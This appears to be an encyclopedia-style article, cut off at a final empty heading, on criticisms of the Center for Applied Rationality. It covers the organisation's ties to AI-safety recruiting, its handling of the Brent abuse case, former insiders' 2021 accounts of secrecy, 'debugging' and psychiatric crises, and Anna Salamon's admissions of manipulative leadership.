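# Criticisms of the Center for Applied Rationality and Anna Salamon's public account of its mistakes

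## CFAR, its link to AI safety, and the complaints made before October 2021

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making, mostly at residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry. CFAR is part of the rationalist community, the people and groups, many in the San Francisco Bay Area, that gather around the web forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. It also steered people into AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, and particularly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation in Berkeley. In October 2021 former insiders published accounts of harm in and around CFAR, and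 Salamon, who had long led it, publicly agreed with some of what they said. Complaints about CFAR had begun at least three years earlier.

Concern about AI preceded CFAR's workshops. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and in 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to address this. Jennifer Kahn reported this in the New York Times in 2016, and Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes the passage. Salamon was CFAR's executive director until the end of 2016, then its president, and by early 2018 also chaired its board. In comments on the EA Forum, Salamon disclosed a seat on MIRI's board too.

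### The workshop

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, brought about 25 paying participants together in a house with about a dozen staff and volunteers for four and a half days. Participants listed "bugs", things in their lives they wanted to fix, and took small classes, often working in pairs, on techniques to try on them. A trigger-action plan ties an intention to a reliable cue, such as taking pills after hanging up a coat. The "inner simulator" class had people picture a plan going ahead and notice what they actually expected to happen. In double crux, two people who disagree look for an underlying belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be wrong.

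In CFAR's late 2025 fundraising post, Salamon wrote that the workshops were valuable less for the techniques than for the conversations. She said people talked about the real causes of their choices and became "at least briefly able to consider changing things they'd taken for granted", including their careers. Many told her they had made their first friends since college there.

The fee was about $3,900. Salamon estimates total attendance at around 1,900 for programmes of this length or longer, counting some people more than once. At about 30 guests each, that is roughly sixty events.

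### Who paid, and for what

Fees did not cover CFAR's costs. Salamon wrote in the same post that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with AI risk in some other way. A good part of the fee income came from the many guests involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. These guests objected less to the price because they regarded it as a charitable expense.

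The largest institutional funder whose grants Rice and Naik listed was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement. It granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in 2016 and another $1 million over two years in 2018, as well as separate grants for summer programmes for younger students. When it made the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years. The one possible exception it named was the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week event that CFAR ran, which had done relatively well at finding staff for MIRI. In December 2016 Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety.

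CFAR's link to AI safety became closest in February 2018, when CFAR and MIRI began to run AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). CFAR (2019) wrote in *Progress Report & Future Plans* that the purpose of AIRCS was to recruit and train programmers for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Half the curriculum was about rationality and half was about alignment. Participants paid nothing, and MIRI's page *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* offered to cover travel from anywhere in the world. MIRI (2019) told its donors that its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops.

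AIRCS took about a third of CFAR's staff time in 2018 and 2019. AIRCS and the summer fellows programme, which were meant to find and train technical safety researchers, together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in those years. Six AIRCS graduates had joined MIRI by the end of 2019. CFAR also looked at 66 alignment researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university centres, and found that 38 had attended some kind of workshop. It credited workshops with a real causal part in at least 15 of those careers. These are CFAR's own estimates, from a fundraising document that clearly offered donors a way to support the training of safety researchers. CFAR conceded there that nobody could say with confidence what those people would have done otherwise.

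### Teacher and recruiter

An organization that both teaches reasoning and recruits for AI safety has a conflict of interest, even if everyone acts in good faith. A teacher of reasoning should accept whatever conclusions the students reach. But if a participant works through the exercises honestly and decides that AI risk is overblown, or real but somebody else's problem, the organization has lost a potential hire even though the teaching may have succeeded. Hires were a large part of what the donors were paying for. The staff also encourage participants to question their jobs and goals in a house full of clever people who mostly agree about what matters most.

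Guests could allow for that only if they knew about it, and many probably didn't. In the 2019 report CFAR called itself "really quite bad at explaining its goals". People who had dealt with it extensively still had seriously mistaken impressions of what it was trying to achieve. Its actual aim was to spread particular norms of thinking among a particular set of people, which is a good deal narrower than the name suggests. (Salamon later faulted her own habit of ranking guests by their use to AI safety.)

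AIRCS recruited openly, but at least one applicant found it hard to be assessed for a job while taking part in the workshop. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a post from early 2020, an applicant named Arthur described MIRI's hiring process. After a programming quiz and two interviews, MIRI set him a paid two-day coding task and, without waiting for the result, invited him to the workshop so that it could meet him before deciding. The instructors asked everyone there to practise CFAR's techniques on a personal problem. Arthur's main problem was that he needed a salary, and the people helping him think it through might also have a say in whether he got one. The workshop also included circling, a group exercise in which people describe what they feel and notice about one another in the moment. Arthur understood this as a request to be as honest as possible in front of a prospective employer. During a trip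 to the beach, he told the recruiter that the mix of workshop and job interview was hard to handle, and that knowing he would not get the internship would make the week easier. He added that he was not asking for an answer, but later wrote that this was dishonest, because he did want one and felt that asking would lower his chances. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop.

This is one man's account, and he wrote that his rejection had probably coloured it, though he was glad he had gone. Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI recruiter, disputed the description of circling and several reported remarks, but he confirmed the most important points, that the workshop had settled the decision and that the arrangement was awkward. He wrote that he wished he knew how to do it better. Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that it counted as a good outcome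 if a guest went home having learned that AI safety was a poor fit. She may well have been sincere, but the problem remains, because Arthur hid what he wanted on account of what the staff could decide about him, even if they wished him well.

### The Brent case

The complaint that harmed CFAR most in these years concerned alleged abuse by a man whom CFAR's statements call Brent. In 2017 CFAR had appointed three unpaid volunteers, one of them a member of its staff, to hear disputes among its alumni. A former partner of Brent's brought the allegations to this panel, the Alumni Community Disputes Council, in January 2018. Brent had attended two workshops as a participant and had helped at three other events, including a summer programme for high school students. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and Salamon and the executive director, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, followed the recommendation.

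That September, three posts on Medium made allegations against Brent public. The panel responded with an email, for which CFAR apologised two days later. The email had named the accuser, who had trusted the panel to be discreet. It had also presented a narrow finding about access to CFAR's events as something close to a general judgement of Brent, and had wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR disbanded the panel and provisionally banned Brent.

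CFAR followed up with a full account in March 2019, *CFAR's mistakes regarding Brent*. It considered the allegations credible and said it had had enough evidence, long before they became public, to notice that Brent might be dangerous. Many staff had found him manipulative or unethical at times. They kept him away from some events, case by case and without a policy, and none of them thought to look up his past writings online, which might have revealed that several earlier communities had thrown him out. The panel's report to the leadership left out the allegations of abuse for privacy reasons and repeated Brent's own story about himself so closely that CFAR compared it to "a pro-Brent press release". CFAR wrote that the leadership should have seen that something was wrong with the report.

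CFAR traced all this to two failings. First, it had hardly thought of protecting guests from bad actors as part of its job, and it worked on curriculum and operations while spending little time vetting volunteers. Second, it had relied on its people's judgement where it needed procedures that would work even when someone was manipulating those people. For instance, the panel had no rule about when to contact an accused person's other former partners, because CFAR had never made sure the panel studied how to investigate abuse. CFAR knew of no serious harm that had come directly from Brent's dealings with it, but many people said they had met him at its events or trusted him more because they had seen him there.

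CFAR said much less about its remedies than about its mistakes. It promised to be more cautious about whom it invited and to have policies that would make it easier for staff to veto an invitation or raise a concern, but it did not set those policies out. The December 2019 progress report mentions reformed hiring, admissions and conduct policies in a single sentence, which CFAR added on 29 December, after first publishing the report without mentioning Brent. The most concrete change, which Salamon later described on the EA Forum, was that CFAR stopped running programmes for minors.

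A CFAR staff member's departure was part of the same affair. During the 2017 summer programme, Brent wanted to invite a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival, and he persuaded the staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in to prevent it, but the student had already decided not to go. CFAR did not believe that any student was harmed. The 2019 statement does not name the staff member. It attributes the lapse mostly to Brent's influence and gives two reasons for parting ways: this incident and "a general shared sense of heading in different directions". The staff member left in November 2018 and would hold no staff or volunteer role in future, but remained welcome as an alumnus. In the 2025 fundraising post, Salamon quoted that last provision as being about Smith, the co-founder, whose return CFAR was by then considering.

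CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 because of the affair. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, gave CFAR $150,000 to help it get through the next few months without major cuts.

### A protest and a question session

On 15 November 2019 four people in Guy Fawkes masks, including the blogger known as Ziz, protested at a camp in Sonoma County where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. Children nearby were frightened, SWAT teams arrived, and police closed miles of highway and arrested the four. The reunion resumed the next day. Rice and Naik, who give this account, do not say who called the police. They describe the protest as part of a series of accusations against CFAR's leaders over the preceding months. Pete Michaud, a former executive director, responded in December by publicly defending Salamon against what he called "untrue and ungrounded accusations".

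Quieter criticism came a month later from people who liked CFAR. In December its staff took questions on LessWrong, in CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), and Ben Pace asked the one that Salamon called her favourite. Pace had got a lot out of CFAR's events, but he worried that CFAR and its alumni were exploring things like circling, chakras and enlightenment without ever producing explicit claims that outsiders could check. After ten or twenty years of that, he wrote, outsiders could not tell CFAR from the many other groups that had studied their own minds and lost touch with reality. Adam Scholl, an instructor, replied that CFAR's work was more to help create scientists than to do science, and that it had borrowed circling to address a real weakness in the people it taught. He conceded that CFAR had for a while employed a few people who seemed to care about circling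 for its own sake, and who sometimes discussed it in ways that struck him as "epistemically unhealthy".

According to the progress report, five of the thirteen long-term employees who had left by then cited burnout as a substantial reason. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a final "exit grant" of $375,000, about a year's support. The pandemic then stopped CFAR's workshops.

### Leverage Research, October 2021

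The complaints about CFAR resurfaced after a post about a different organisation, Geoff Anders's Leverage Research. Founded in 2011, Leverage combined psychological self-improvement with plans to improve the world, and its original form broke up in 2019. Zoe Curzi, who had worked there, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on Medium on 13 October 2021. Readers discussed Curzi's post under an earlier anonymous one, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. They picked out an informal agreement that departing staff would not speak badly of Leverage, and a supervisor who treated taking over the US government as daunting but inevitable.

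In another LessWrong thread, *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 supported much of Curzi's account. This visitor wrote that members worked about 80 hours a week and believed they could change human nature almost at will. They planned to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk through "debugging", conversations in which one person helps another find and change the habits or beliefs that hold them back. The visitor had not come across the agreement, or the talk of "demons" in Curzi's account. Two former employees, writing anonymously in the earlier thread, said the criticisms did not match their own experience, and one denied that Leverage's stated purpose had been to take over the government.

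Concerns about Leverage led easily to questions about CFAR. Anders had attended a CFAR workshop in 2012. A 2016 fellowship housed at Leverage had taught a compressed version of CFAR's course alongside Leverage's own ideas, and both organisations asked people to rework their minds because the stakes were very large. The 2014 visitor rated several groups on how far they distorted their members' sense of reality, giving Leverage about nine and MIRI, CFAR and the rest no higher than seven. The visitor meant this as a contrast, but seven is still high, and other readers at once asked for comparable information about MIRI and CFAR. When one of them accused CFAR's people of noticing harm and letting it continue, Salamon denied having meant to tolerate serious harm, but wrote that she "should've been much quicker on the uptake about Brent".

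She had also told readers about a recent gathering where current and former staff tried to describe what had happened at CFAR, especially anything people had tried to hide. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, replied that he had declined his invitation because he could not believe he would be welcome or safe there. Within a week of Curzi's post, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, published a post about MIRI and CFAR modelled on Curzi's.

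## What former insiders alleged in 2021 and how others answered

Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She was never on CFAR's staff, but she went to its events and spent most of her social life in the same community. Taylor (2021) claimed in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what readers found bad in Curzi's account of Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, in roughly the same years.

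### Taylor's account

Taylor's case is most persuasive as a series of steps, each reasonable to someone who has accepted the one before. It starts in early 2017, when a belief was spreading that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across the board, was perhaps five to fifteen years away. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to share this belief. If AGI was that close and likely to be catastrophic, research that sped it up was dangerous. MIRI therefore became very secretive. It told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to admit they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to go through an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

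The caution soon extended to opinions. Taylor doubted that AGI was near and wanted to write a blog post estimating when it would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation among rationalists about timing would bring AGI sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she disagreed about the timing, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. Taylor added that Yudkowsky would reject that argument. She found it hard even to complain about the silence, because a complaint would have touched on what she was supposed to keep quiet about.

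Several people told Taylor that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky, and that MIRI could outpace everyone else partly because its people were "actually trying". She gradually came to feel that solving alignment was her job specifically. If so much depended on a few minds, improving them was urgent, and debugging was meant to do that. Salamon did a lot of it. Taylor agreed with the blogger Ben Hoffman that every conversation with Salamon turned into Salamon debugging you. People with more standing debugged people with less, and could call them "defensive" without accepting the same criticism in return. Taylor had heard that debugging at CFAR got mixed up with disputes that could end in someone leaving the organisation.

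Someone in this position has few of the ordinary ways left to find out that she is wrong. The evidence that would justify the secrecy is secret, she can't discuss her doubts openly, and the people she might confide in may treat those doubts as a fault in her. Taylor asked whether it was surprising that, after more than a year of being encouraged to consider that a blog post could destroy the world, she came to believe she could destroy everything through "subtle mental movements".

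Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017. By her account it involved psychedelics, which she took while trying to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and was then severely depressed for months. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and was harming the people around her with her mind. She also counted at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the social circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR. At least one of those people had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it more briefly.

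Taylor qualified her criticisms more than many of her readers noticed. She disliked the word "cult" because it made ordinary companies look harmless, when she thought they often damaged their staff too. She admitted that the other cases were hard to blame on either organisation, since some of the people had worked for neither. She thought most of CFAR's techniques were fine. She had done some of her best research at MIRI and was "not sad" to have chosen it over Google or academia.

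### What her MIRI colleagues said

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied under the post that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but thought she had misconstrued some of his conversations with her. She had written that he said "we" must save the world by having a limited AI design the nanotechnology needed to copy a human mind into a computer. Soares said that this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity. He also remembered regular misunderstandings of this kind before she left. Taylor linked his correction from her post.

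On the rest, Soares more or less endorsed the recollections of another MIRI colleague, who posts as orthonormal, and these confirm much of the chain. MIRI's leaders had moved sharply towards expecting AGI soon and had repeatedly tried to persuade the staff. Orthonormal saw nothing sinister in that, because the leaders sincerely believed it and a team works better if everyone takes the same possibility seriously. There was some secrecy, though orthonormal didn't recall any ban on knowing roughly what a colleague was doing. Staff regarded Yudkowsky as exceptionally important, and joked about how far the odds of success would fall if a bus hit a given researcher. Orthonormal also believed that serious mental health problems were significantly more common around MIRI and CFAR than elsewhere, and thought scrupulosity, an excessive fear of doing wrong, was common to several of the breakdowns.

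People who thought well of MIRI support the early parts of Taylor's account, which concern short timelines, secrecy and a sense of special importance. Taylor's own evidence is weakest on debugging, since some of what she knew about it at CFAR was hearsay.

### PhoenixFriend and the staff of CFAR

Someone who had worked at CFAR, writing as PhoenixFriend, alleged in a long comment that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by Salamon and other leaders, while leaders could easily avoid it themselves. PhoenixFriend wrote that this debugging, together with compulsory circling, made it hard to keep "the privacy and integrity of your mind". Several people who had worked at CFAR replied, and their answers differed.

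Eli Tyre, who worked for CFAR from 2016 to 2020, called the claim about debugging false or at least far too general. He said he could decline such conversations with Salamon whenever he liked, had a deep one about every four months, and sometimes took the role of debugger himself. He conceded that early on he had been too willing to defer to her and might have changed direction at her suggestion without really seeing why. Duncan Sabien, who was there from 2015 to 2018, found the description more extreme than anything he had seen, but it did not surprise him.

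Salamon went further than either of them. She could think of at least three people at CFAR who had had a lot of debugging "sort of forced on them", as a visible expectation of their job or of their check-in meetings. She called this "clearly not okay in hindsight" and noted that therapists' ethical guidelines had long warned against it. She thought most staff had experienced little or none of it, and that it was worse in the early years. When another colleague put the number at about three and played down the harm, she replied that it had happened to more people, and had sometimes been worse, than he or she suggested. Her admission carries more weight than Tyre's denial because he could speak only for his own treatment, while she was the person PhoenixFriend had accused and had every reason to minimise the problem.

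The complaint about circling also held up fairly well. Sabien recalled a period when the staff trusted one another enough to talk safely about very intimate things. CFAR then brought in several new people without preparation and expected everyone to stay just as open. He boycotted the sessions for several months, until he was told they were part of the job. Salamon deferred to his version.

PhoenixFriend had also described strong social pressure to defer to Salamon's judgement. Sabien hadn't felt this pressure, and had seen Salamon try hard to stop people from anchoring on her reactions. Salamon agreed with PhoenixFriend. She said she used to withhold her opinions and reasoning while presenting one piece of evidence after another against the other person's view, until they gave in and deferred to her, which on some level she had wanted.

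Other charges held up less well. PhoenixFriend claimed that psychedelic use was common among CFAR's leaders and that staff imitated them. Sabien reported seeing no such culture and said that staff had discouraged the subject when guests raised it. Tyre remembered Salamon calling psychedelics destabilising, and a full-time employee from 2014 to 2016 also denied any major pressure to take them. But one guest instructor from the earlier years wrote that what they had seen and heard at the time supported PhoenixFriend's claim. PhoenixFriend also alleged that leaders practised "narrativemancy", casting colleagues as characters in a fairy tale and drawing confident conclusions from the plot. Sabien called this outright false. Salamon thought it mostly or almost entirely false, though she could think of one over-the-top conversation that might have prompted it.

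PhoenixFriend also wrote that at least four people who had worked "in some capacity" with CFAR or MIRI had had psychotic episodes. Tyre knew of none among CFAR's past or present staff. Sabien could think of nobody he had worked with for any length of time who had had one, and wondered whether "in some capacity" covered something like the 500 people closest to the two organisations. Salamon recalled that an early, peripheral staff member had left CFAR for a mental institution. She thought the way debugging and job trials worked had plausibly contributed and that work stress definitely had, along with an earlier condition that CFAR had not known about.

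There are reasons not to settle these disagreements by how many people took each side. Sabien pointed out that he had held a fairly secure position and was rather socially oblivious. Another commenter suggested that people may hide bad behaviour from the colleagues who would object to it, and Sabien replied that this had happened to him with Brent. Salamon disclosed that her first draft had been more welcoming to PhoenixFriend, and that she had stated her disagreements more sharply after a colleague complained that the draft would mislead readers. She still believed that PhoenixFriend had seen real things that many of those who downvoted the comment had not.

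### Alexander's rival explanation

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a blogger widely read among rationalists, belonged to neither organisation but wrote the reply that did most to change readers' minds. He argued that Taylor had left out the most important fact about the crises, Michael Vassar's influence. Vassar had run MIRI long before and had since become a harsh critic of it. According to Alexander, Vassar and his friends believed that ordinary society was corrupt and traumatising, and tried to "jailbreak" people from it with gruelling conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. Alexander said that most or perhaps all of the people in Taylor's cluster had been involved with this circle or with the one around Ziz, which he regarded as its offshoot. He thought MIRI and CFAR were connected to the crises mainly because Vassar's circle recruited from their social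 network.

Alexander also defended MIRI's treatment of Taylor. She had complained that people called her crazy for suggesting that one person might subtly plant mental processes in another. Alexander thought MIRI had been right to worry, and that psychosis was an emergency and very rarely a useful exploration. He admitted he had no hard evidence for some of his points. He was on cordial terms with Vassar, did not think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose, and saw no need to ostracise the group, except perhaps around especially vulnerable people.

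Taylor first answered that Alexander was crediting Vassar with powers much like those Leverage's members had feared in one another, a fear that rationalists were then mocking. The case against Vassar depends on conversation being able to drive people mad, and if it can, Leverage had been worrying about something real. Alexander conceded that he was being "somewhat inconsistent" and preferred that to forcing a conclusion too early. Another commenter suggested that only a very few people have such influence. That would make Alexander's position consistent, but it doesn't show that Vassar is one of those people.

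Alexander revised the claim in an update to the comment after speaking with Vassar, who disputed it. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community, and that some of those people had been influenced by Vassar, who may not have been a central member himself. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, and Vassar still denied it. As another forum user later understood it, Alexander then came to think the link was mostly correlation and apologised to both Vassar and Taylor.

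In December, Taylor reported in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that her October post had stood above +200 votes before Alexander commented. It had since fallen to +61, while his comment stood at +382. She inferred that readers thought he had discredited her.

She answered each of his claims. She said she had been taking psychedelics before she talked with Vassar at any length, and had already felt that people around her were doing harm, so talking it over with him was a relief. Friends had looked after her at home for a week and then, in communication with Vassar, decided to send her to hospital, which she now thought reasonable. Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked with him a good deal had written that he was not the main cause. A third had said a fixation on Vassar helped bring on the crisis, but had hardly spoken to him and knew his ideas mostly through others. She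 added that at least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without significant contact with either Vassar or Ziz.

Taylor put more of the blame on the work. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, including the possibility of a future AI torturing people in astronomical numbers. She wrote that when she imagined during her psychosis that she had created hell, she was extending a line of thought from her work. She made a "highly-uncertain guess" that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her break than Vassar had, though she doubted it made much sense to divide the blame among individuals.

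Her evidence is good against the simplest version of Alexander's account, in which Vassar supplies both the drugs and the paranoia, but it is weaker support for her own account. People build delusions out of whatever is on their minds, so a delusion about AI and hell shows where its content came from but not why the psychosis began.

The drug question is also unclear because accounts of Vassar's advice conflict. Of two people who told Taylor's readers about their own experience, one said Vassar had encouraged them to take fewer drugs, while the other said they had refused psychedelics he recommended. In *The Speed of Rumor* (2022), a community member described hearing from someone that Vassar urged people to take high doses. The writer objected that Vassar had encouraged them to take psychedelics only at ordinary doses. The other person then corrected the story, saying that someone who had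 a psychotic break had reported taking high doses but had not attributed this to Vassar.

### Why the cause is still open

No one in the argument could say how many people the cases came from. If there were four cases from 2017 to 2019, Taylor and the three others she counted, the yearly rate would be about one in 38 for a circle of 50 people and one in 375 for the 500 people Sabien mentioned. It would be about one in 1,400 if the circle included everyone who had been to a workshop, based on CFAR's roughly 1,900 attendances. A rate of one in 38 would be alarming in any group, but one in 1,400 might be unremarkable. People don't agree on who belongs in Taylor's circle, and they tend to decide after hearing about the cases, which pushes the estimated rate up. Unreported cases would make the estimate too low.

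Commenters used graduate students as a comparison. One recalled that 30 to 40 per cent of them had diagnosed depression or anxiety. Another checked the research and found pooled figures of 24 per cent for depression and 17 per cent for anxiety, from questionnaires that overstate depression roughly twofold. Even the corrected figures don't help much, because the dispute was about psychosis and hospital admissions, which are far rarer.

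At least three explanations fit what people reported, and they can all be partly true. The first is that MIRI and CFAR attracted people who took strange arguments very seriously and might have had crises wherever they worked. Taylor doubted that MIRI would have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgement against an organisation's. The second is drugs, as Taylor's own break involved both psychedelics and days of lost sleep. The third is pressure from the work and the people around it. Taylor favoured this explanation, and Alexander offered a different form of it, in which a social circle had made people ill.

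To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to fix the list of people before looking for cases, such as everyone on the staff of MIRI and CFAR in those years and everyone who came to a workshop. For each person, they would need the date any crisis began and a record of earlier illness, drug use, loss of sleep, and contact with debugging, secret research and Vassar's circle. They would also need a comparison group, such as applicants whom MIRI or CFAR had turned down. If selection explains the cases, the rejected applicants should have had about as many. If drugs explain them, the cases should follow drug use regardless of employer. If workplace pressure explains them, crises should be more common among the people under the most pressure and should begin after they arrived, even among those who took no drugs. With so few cases, and people like Taylor exposed to nearly everything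 at once, even a careful study might fail to separate these explanations.

A smaller inquiry could still have settled some facts about CFAR. Salamon offered to give the email addresses of its past and present staff to any trusted person who would survey them anonymously about debugging and publish the results.

Without evidence of that kind, Taylor's chain is a believable account of how people came to feel trapped and frightened, but it does not establish that MIRI or CFAR caused a psychosis. Alexander's account does not establish that Vassar caused one either.

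### Was it like Leverage?

Taylor thought Leverage had done better in one respect. Its members could talk fairly openly about strange ideas such as harmful mental influence, whereas people around MIRI and CFAR discussed them covertly and worried about being called crazy. She guessed that this was why the people most troubled by the ideas became isolated and were hospitalised. Her guess depends on no one at Leverage having been hospitalised, which she assumed without knowing. She acknowledged that MIRI had put less time pressure on its staff than Leverage had.

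PhoenixFriend also said that goal factoring, a CFAR technique, came directly and in large part from Connection Theory, Anders's theory of the mind. In goal factoring, people list what they want from an activity and look for other ways to get each part of it. Salamon answered that she had taught an early version in 2012, before Anders taught anything at CFAR, but that he had then developed it and taught it at many workshops.

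Salamon had at first written that Taylor's post represented her views, and two of her colleagues protested that this was badly misleading. Tyre wrote that she had privately agreed with him that Leverage was much worse. He estimated that superiors at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours debugging subordinates, as an institutional practice that took up much of a person's day. The other colleague pointed out that CFAR had never made staff sign a promise not to speak badly of it, and that they criticised it more often than they praised it. Orthonormal wrote that MIRI and CFAR had hurt people by accident and were worse off for losing the staff who burned out, whereas Curzi had accused Leverage of harming its members in order to keep hold of them.

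Salamon accepted that she had given readers a false impression. She guessed that a random secular American, or a random LessWrong reader, would be "at least 10x more horrified" by watching the life of someone on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by watching the life of someone on the staff of MIRI or CFAR.

That guess is about how things would look from outside, and Salamon thought the damage itself differed by less. She had talked with several former Leverage people that week, and they seemed to her to have "intact souls". Her best guess was that both the average workplace and CFAR, for most of its ten years, had done more than a tenth as much damage to most employees' basic human capacities as Leverage did in its worst period. One reader objected that she had spent those ten years mostly among people close to CFAR, and asked how she could know what the average workplace was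 like.

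## Anna Salamon's account of what CFAR did wrong

Salamon's own criticism of CFAR went well beyond debugging. Taylor wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that in 2017 she thought CFAR was "pretty corrupt". A reader pointed out that Salamon was one of CFAR's leaders and asked how she could agree with the post. Salamon replied that she came to see she had "been doing it wrong". A CFAR board member then asked her to explain what she meant by "corrupt".

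### What Salamon meant by "corrupt"

Salamon wrote that there had been no embezzlement. She also guessed that reasonable observers who could watch everything on video would put CFAR in the less corrupt half of American nonprofits of its age and size. The board member had worried that readers would take the word as a comparison, much as they take "tall" to mean taller than most people.

Salamon judged CFAR against what it claimed to be. She thought a sincere twelve-year-old who had read Yudkowsky's essays would have expected something much more straightforward from adults who claimed to be saving the world by learning how to think. After looking up corruption on Wikipedia, she described CFAR's corruption as systemic and as "abuse of discretion". She said that she and her colleagues had been trusted to use their judgement for CFAR's mission, but had used it in ways that predictably served the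 mission badly.

Salamon admitted that she had told different staff members different stories about how the world would be more likely to survive if they did what she wanted, and had adjusted the stories according to how each person responded. By her account, she said nothing she believed to be false, but she chose what to say "in a way that was more manipulative than I let on". She also hoarded information so that other people could not pull CFAR's plans in directions she couldn't predict. She thought her colleagues went along with this partly because they hoped, as she did, that she was doing something good, and partly because it was easier and made them all feel important.

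To protect themselves, the staff would have needed to know what Salamon was leaving out, and she controlled that information. Checking her statements would not have helped, because each one was true as far as she knew.

Salamon thought most organisations behave roughly this way, and that CFAR had copied much of this behaviour from them. She objected that it could not produce the uncommon results CFAR wanted, had wasted good people's time and money, and had made work on rationality look unrewarding before anyone had tried a simpler approach. She feared that saying so would make the staff look bad, when many had made sacrifices at her request.

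### Why CFAR did not get further

Salamon wrote in a LessWrong thread that CFAR ran into the same problem as nearly every self-help movement since the 1960s. After a reader who posts as gjm complained that she hadn't said what the problem was, she tried to explain it more fully in *Comment reply* (2022). Her main guess was that teachers find it easy and rewarding to give students what they will respond to, and much harder to work out what really helps them think. She also suggested that years of teaching the easy way make people worse at working out what helps.

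gjm had suggested five possible explanations. Salamon accepted two of them, that it is difficult to tell good techniques from bad ones in this field and that self-help groups easily turn into cults, and she added two of her own. She passed over the suggestion that such groups give individuals many chances to behave badly and ruin things for everyone. That is a surprising omission after the Brent case, although she may have felt it had little to do with the curriculum.

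Salamon begins her explanation by saying that nobody she knew could work out what all the parts of the mind are for, so people who rearranged their minds according to a theory could easily break something useful. She had heard from several adults who had decided as children never to get angry, usually to avoid resembling an angry parent, but had only cut themselves off from their anger. Adults face harder versions of this problem, such as judging whether it is safe to get rid of a reluctance to think about something. These mistakes are difficult to undo because the person has altered the faculties they would need to notice them.

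Mixed motives made this worse. Participants might learn a technique to impress people or win a teacher's favour. Instructors might want influence, and an organisation might want recruits whose behaviour it could predict, which gives applicants a reason to fake the right sort of personality. Salamon saw a similar problem in people working alone. Many asked her to help them spend more hours on their current goals, without burnouts or idle periods, or to help them "convince" themselves of things they already believed. She was wary of these requests because boredom and idle time often allow people to notice that their goals should change.

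An outside test might have caught such errors. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that rationality teachers should also do something difficult in another field, and that nobody should respect them more for their teaching than for that other work. CFAR mostly had no such test. It kept or dropped classes based on how useful staff felt they were, how much students liked them, and whether staff approved of the changes they saw, including at follow-ups months or years later. These measures don't show whether a class helped anyone solve a real-world problem.

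Salamon thought this had a cause beyond carelessness. Testing a technique on real work is slow, often disappointing, and does little to make a class more exciting. An instructor who cares about both testing and exciting classes will gradually spend more time on the classes people enjoy. She had originally hoped that participants' own goals, such as better careers, relationships or public speaking, would provide the test. But for most of these goals, the quickest way to feel progress is to get better at influencing other people or oneself. She contrasted them with mathematics, programming and woodworking, where persuasion doesn't help much. She included doing science in this second group, but thought being known for good science only partly belonged there.

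AI risk might have worked better, because the staff cared about it intensely and could not solve it by being charming. But it would take far too long to find out whether a workshop had made catastrophe less likely. Staff could see much sooner whether guests were moving into AI safety careers, admired the instructors, or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon wrote that she responded to those signals and that they made her work worse. One exception came from the programmes meant to help MIRI's research, where the philosopher Eugene Gendlin's "Focusing" technique was worth including partly because it helped researchers notice when they were asking slightly the wrong question.

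One commenter thought it was hopeless to combine research on AI with research on human reasoning, and compared it to mixing oxygen with hydrogen. Salamon disagreed. She thought people could sometimes tell fairly quickly whether they were making progress on basic questions such as what intelligence is, and that this had improved the curriculum. She still thought the two kinds of research went well together, provided nobody was aiming at power or persuasion. That condition was hard for CFAR to meet, because its donors were largely paying for recruits.

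### Internal double crux and "Bob"

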